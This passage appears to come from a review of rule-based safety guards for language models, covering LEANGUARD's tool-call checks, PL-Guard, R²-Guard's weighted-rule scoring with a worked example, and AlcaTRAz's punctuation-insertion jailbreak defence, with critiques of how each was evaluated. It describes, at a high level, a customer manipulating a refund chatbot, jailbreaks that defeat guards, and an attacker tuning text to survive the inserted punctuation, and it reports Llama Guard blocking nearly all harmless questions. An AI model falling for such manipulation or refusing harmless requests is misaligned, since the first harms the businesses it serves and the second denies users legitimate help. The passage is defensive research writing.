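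Developers can also apply the check where the facts are already precise. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each tool call an AI agent proposes, such as a payment, before it happens. Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for refunds over $100. The tool call includes the amount, and the shop's own records show whether a manager has approved it, so no language model needs to interpret the conversation. A customer might convince the chatbot that a manager has agreed, but the check would still block the refund. The check guarantees only that the formal rules are followed, and only if the developer can trust its inputs. If the record of approvals came from the chat, the customer could falsify it.

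### Rules for uncertain judgements

Whether a request is harmful is often a matter of degree, so some systems combine logical rules with probabilities. *PL-Guard* (2026) has a language model translate a safety policy into this kind of logic. One rule might classify a response as unsafe if the request is harmful and the response contains harmful instructions. Another might classify a refusal as unnecessary if the request is sensitive but harmless.

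Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, tested a related idea against jailbreaks. Separate classifiers estimate how likely it is that a message belongs to categories such as violence or self-harm, and how likely it is to be unsafe overall. Rules then connect the categories, for example "if violence, then unsafe". Each rule has a weight w. The system considers every combination of true and false and gives it a score:

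score = probability according to the classifiers × e^(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

The final probability that a message is unsafe is the total score of the combinations in which it is unsafe, divided by the total score of all combinations.

Suppose the classifiers give a message a 60% chance of being violent and a 40% chance of being unsafe, and the only rule is "if violence, then unsafe", with a weight of 2:

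| Violent | Unsafe | Probability | Satisfies the rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | Yes | 1.77 |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | No | 0.36 |
| No | Yes | 0.16 | Yes | 1.18 |
| No | No | 0.24 | Yes | 1.77 |

The two unsafe rows add up to 2.96 and all four to 5.09, so the probability that the message is unsafe rises from 40% to 58%. With a threshold of 50%, the system now flags a message it would otherwise have let through. This is not a proof, because the rule only makes one combination less likely and the result depends on the classifiers' estimates.

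Across six sets of attacked prompts, R²-Guard flagged an average of 98.7% of the harmful requests, while Llama Guard flagged 61.9%. A simpler system that took the highest estimate from the same classifiers as R²-Guard flagged 74.7%, which suggests that the rules account for much of the improvement. R²-Guard still flagged 97.3% under an attack optimised on a model trained to imitate it.

However, every request in that test was harmful, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A rule like the one in the example can only raise the estimated danger, and it does so for harmless messages too. Kang and Li made a fairer comparison on six datasets that mix safe and unsafe messages, measuring how well each system separates the two without fixing a threshold. On a scale where 1 is perfect, R²-Guard averaged 0.869, the simpler system 0.816 and Llama Guard 0.772. The rules helped, but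 by much less than in the jailbreak test. None of these datasets tested jailbreaks, so the rate of false alarms under attack remains unclear.

### Rules that change the prompt

Some defences use rules to change a user's message before the model reads it. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) inserts punctuation marks at certain places in the message, following a fixed set of rules that contain no logic and don't decide whether a request is harmful. This approach relies on many jailbreaks needing exact wording, while an ordinary question remains understandable with a few stray symbols. An automatic search found the rules by repeatedly altering and recombining candidates and keeping those that worked best.

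The researchers tested 33 open-weight models on 22 kinds of jailbreak. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 10 for how fully it complied with the harmful request. With added punctuation, the share of responses scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. On 1,120 harmless questions, scored so that higher meant a better answer, the average fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. But these questions were short and simple, and added punctuation could do more damage to computer code or a table of figures.

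In the same study, only 6.0% of jailbreak responses scored 8 or more with Llama Guard in place, but responses to harmless questions averaged 1.10, so it must have blocked nearly all of those questions. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chao and colleagues, in which Llama Guard missed most of the jailbreaks. Reš and colleagues caution that their figure may depend on the threshold and on how they set up the system.

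The learned rules were not compared with randomly inserted punctuation, so the search may have been unnecessary. The same judge model guided the search and scored the final test, which could make the rules look better than they are. All the jailbreaks were prepared in advance against undefended models, but an attacker who knows the rules can look for text that still works after the punctuation is inserted. The defence already did poorly against one kind of jailbreak whose text is found by automatic search, where the median score was still 8.
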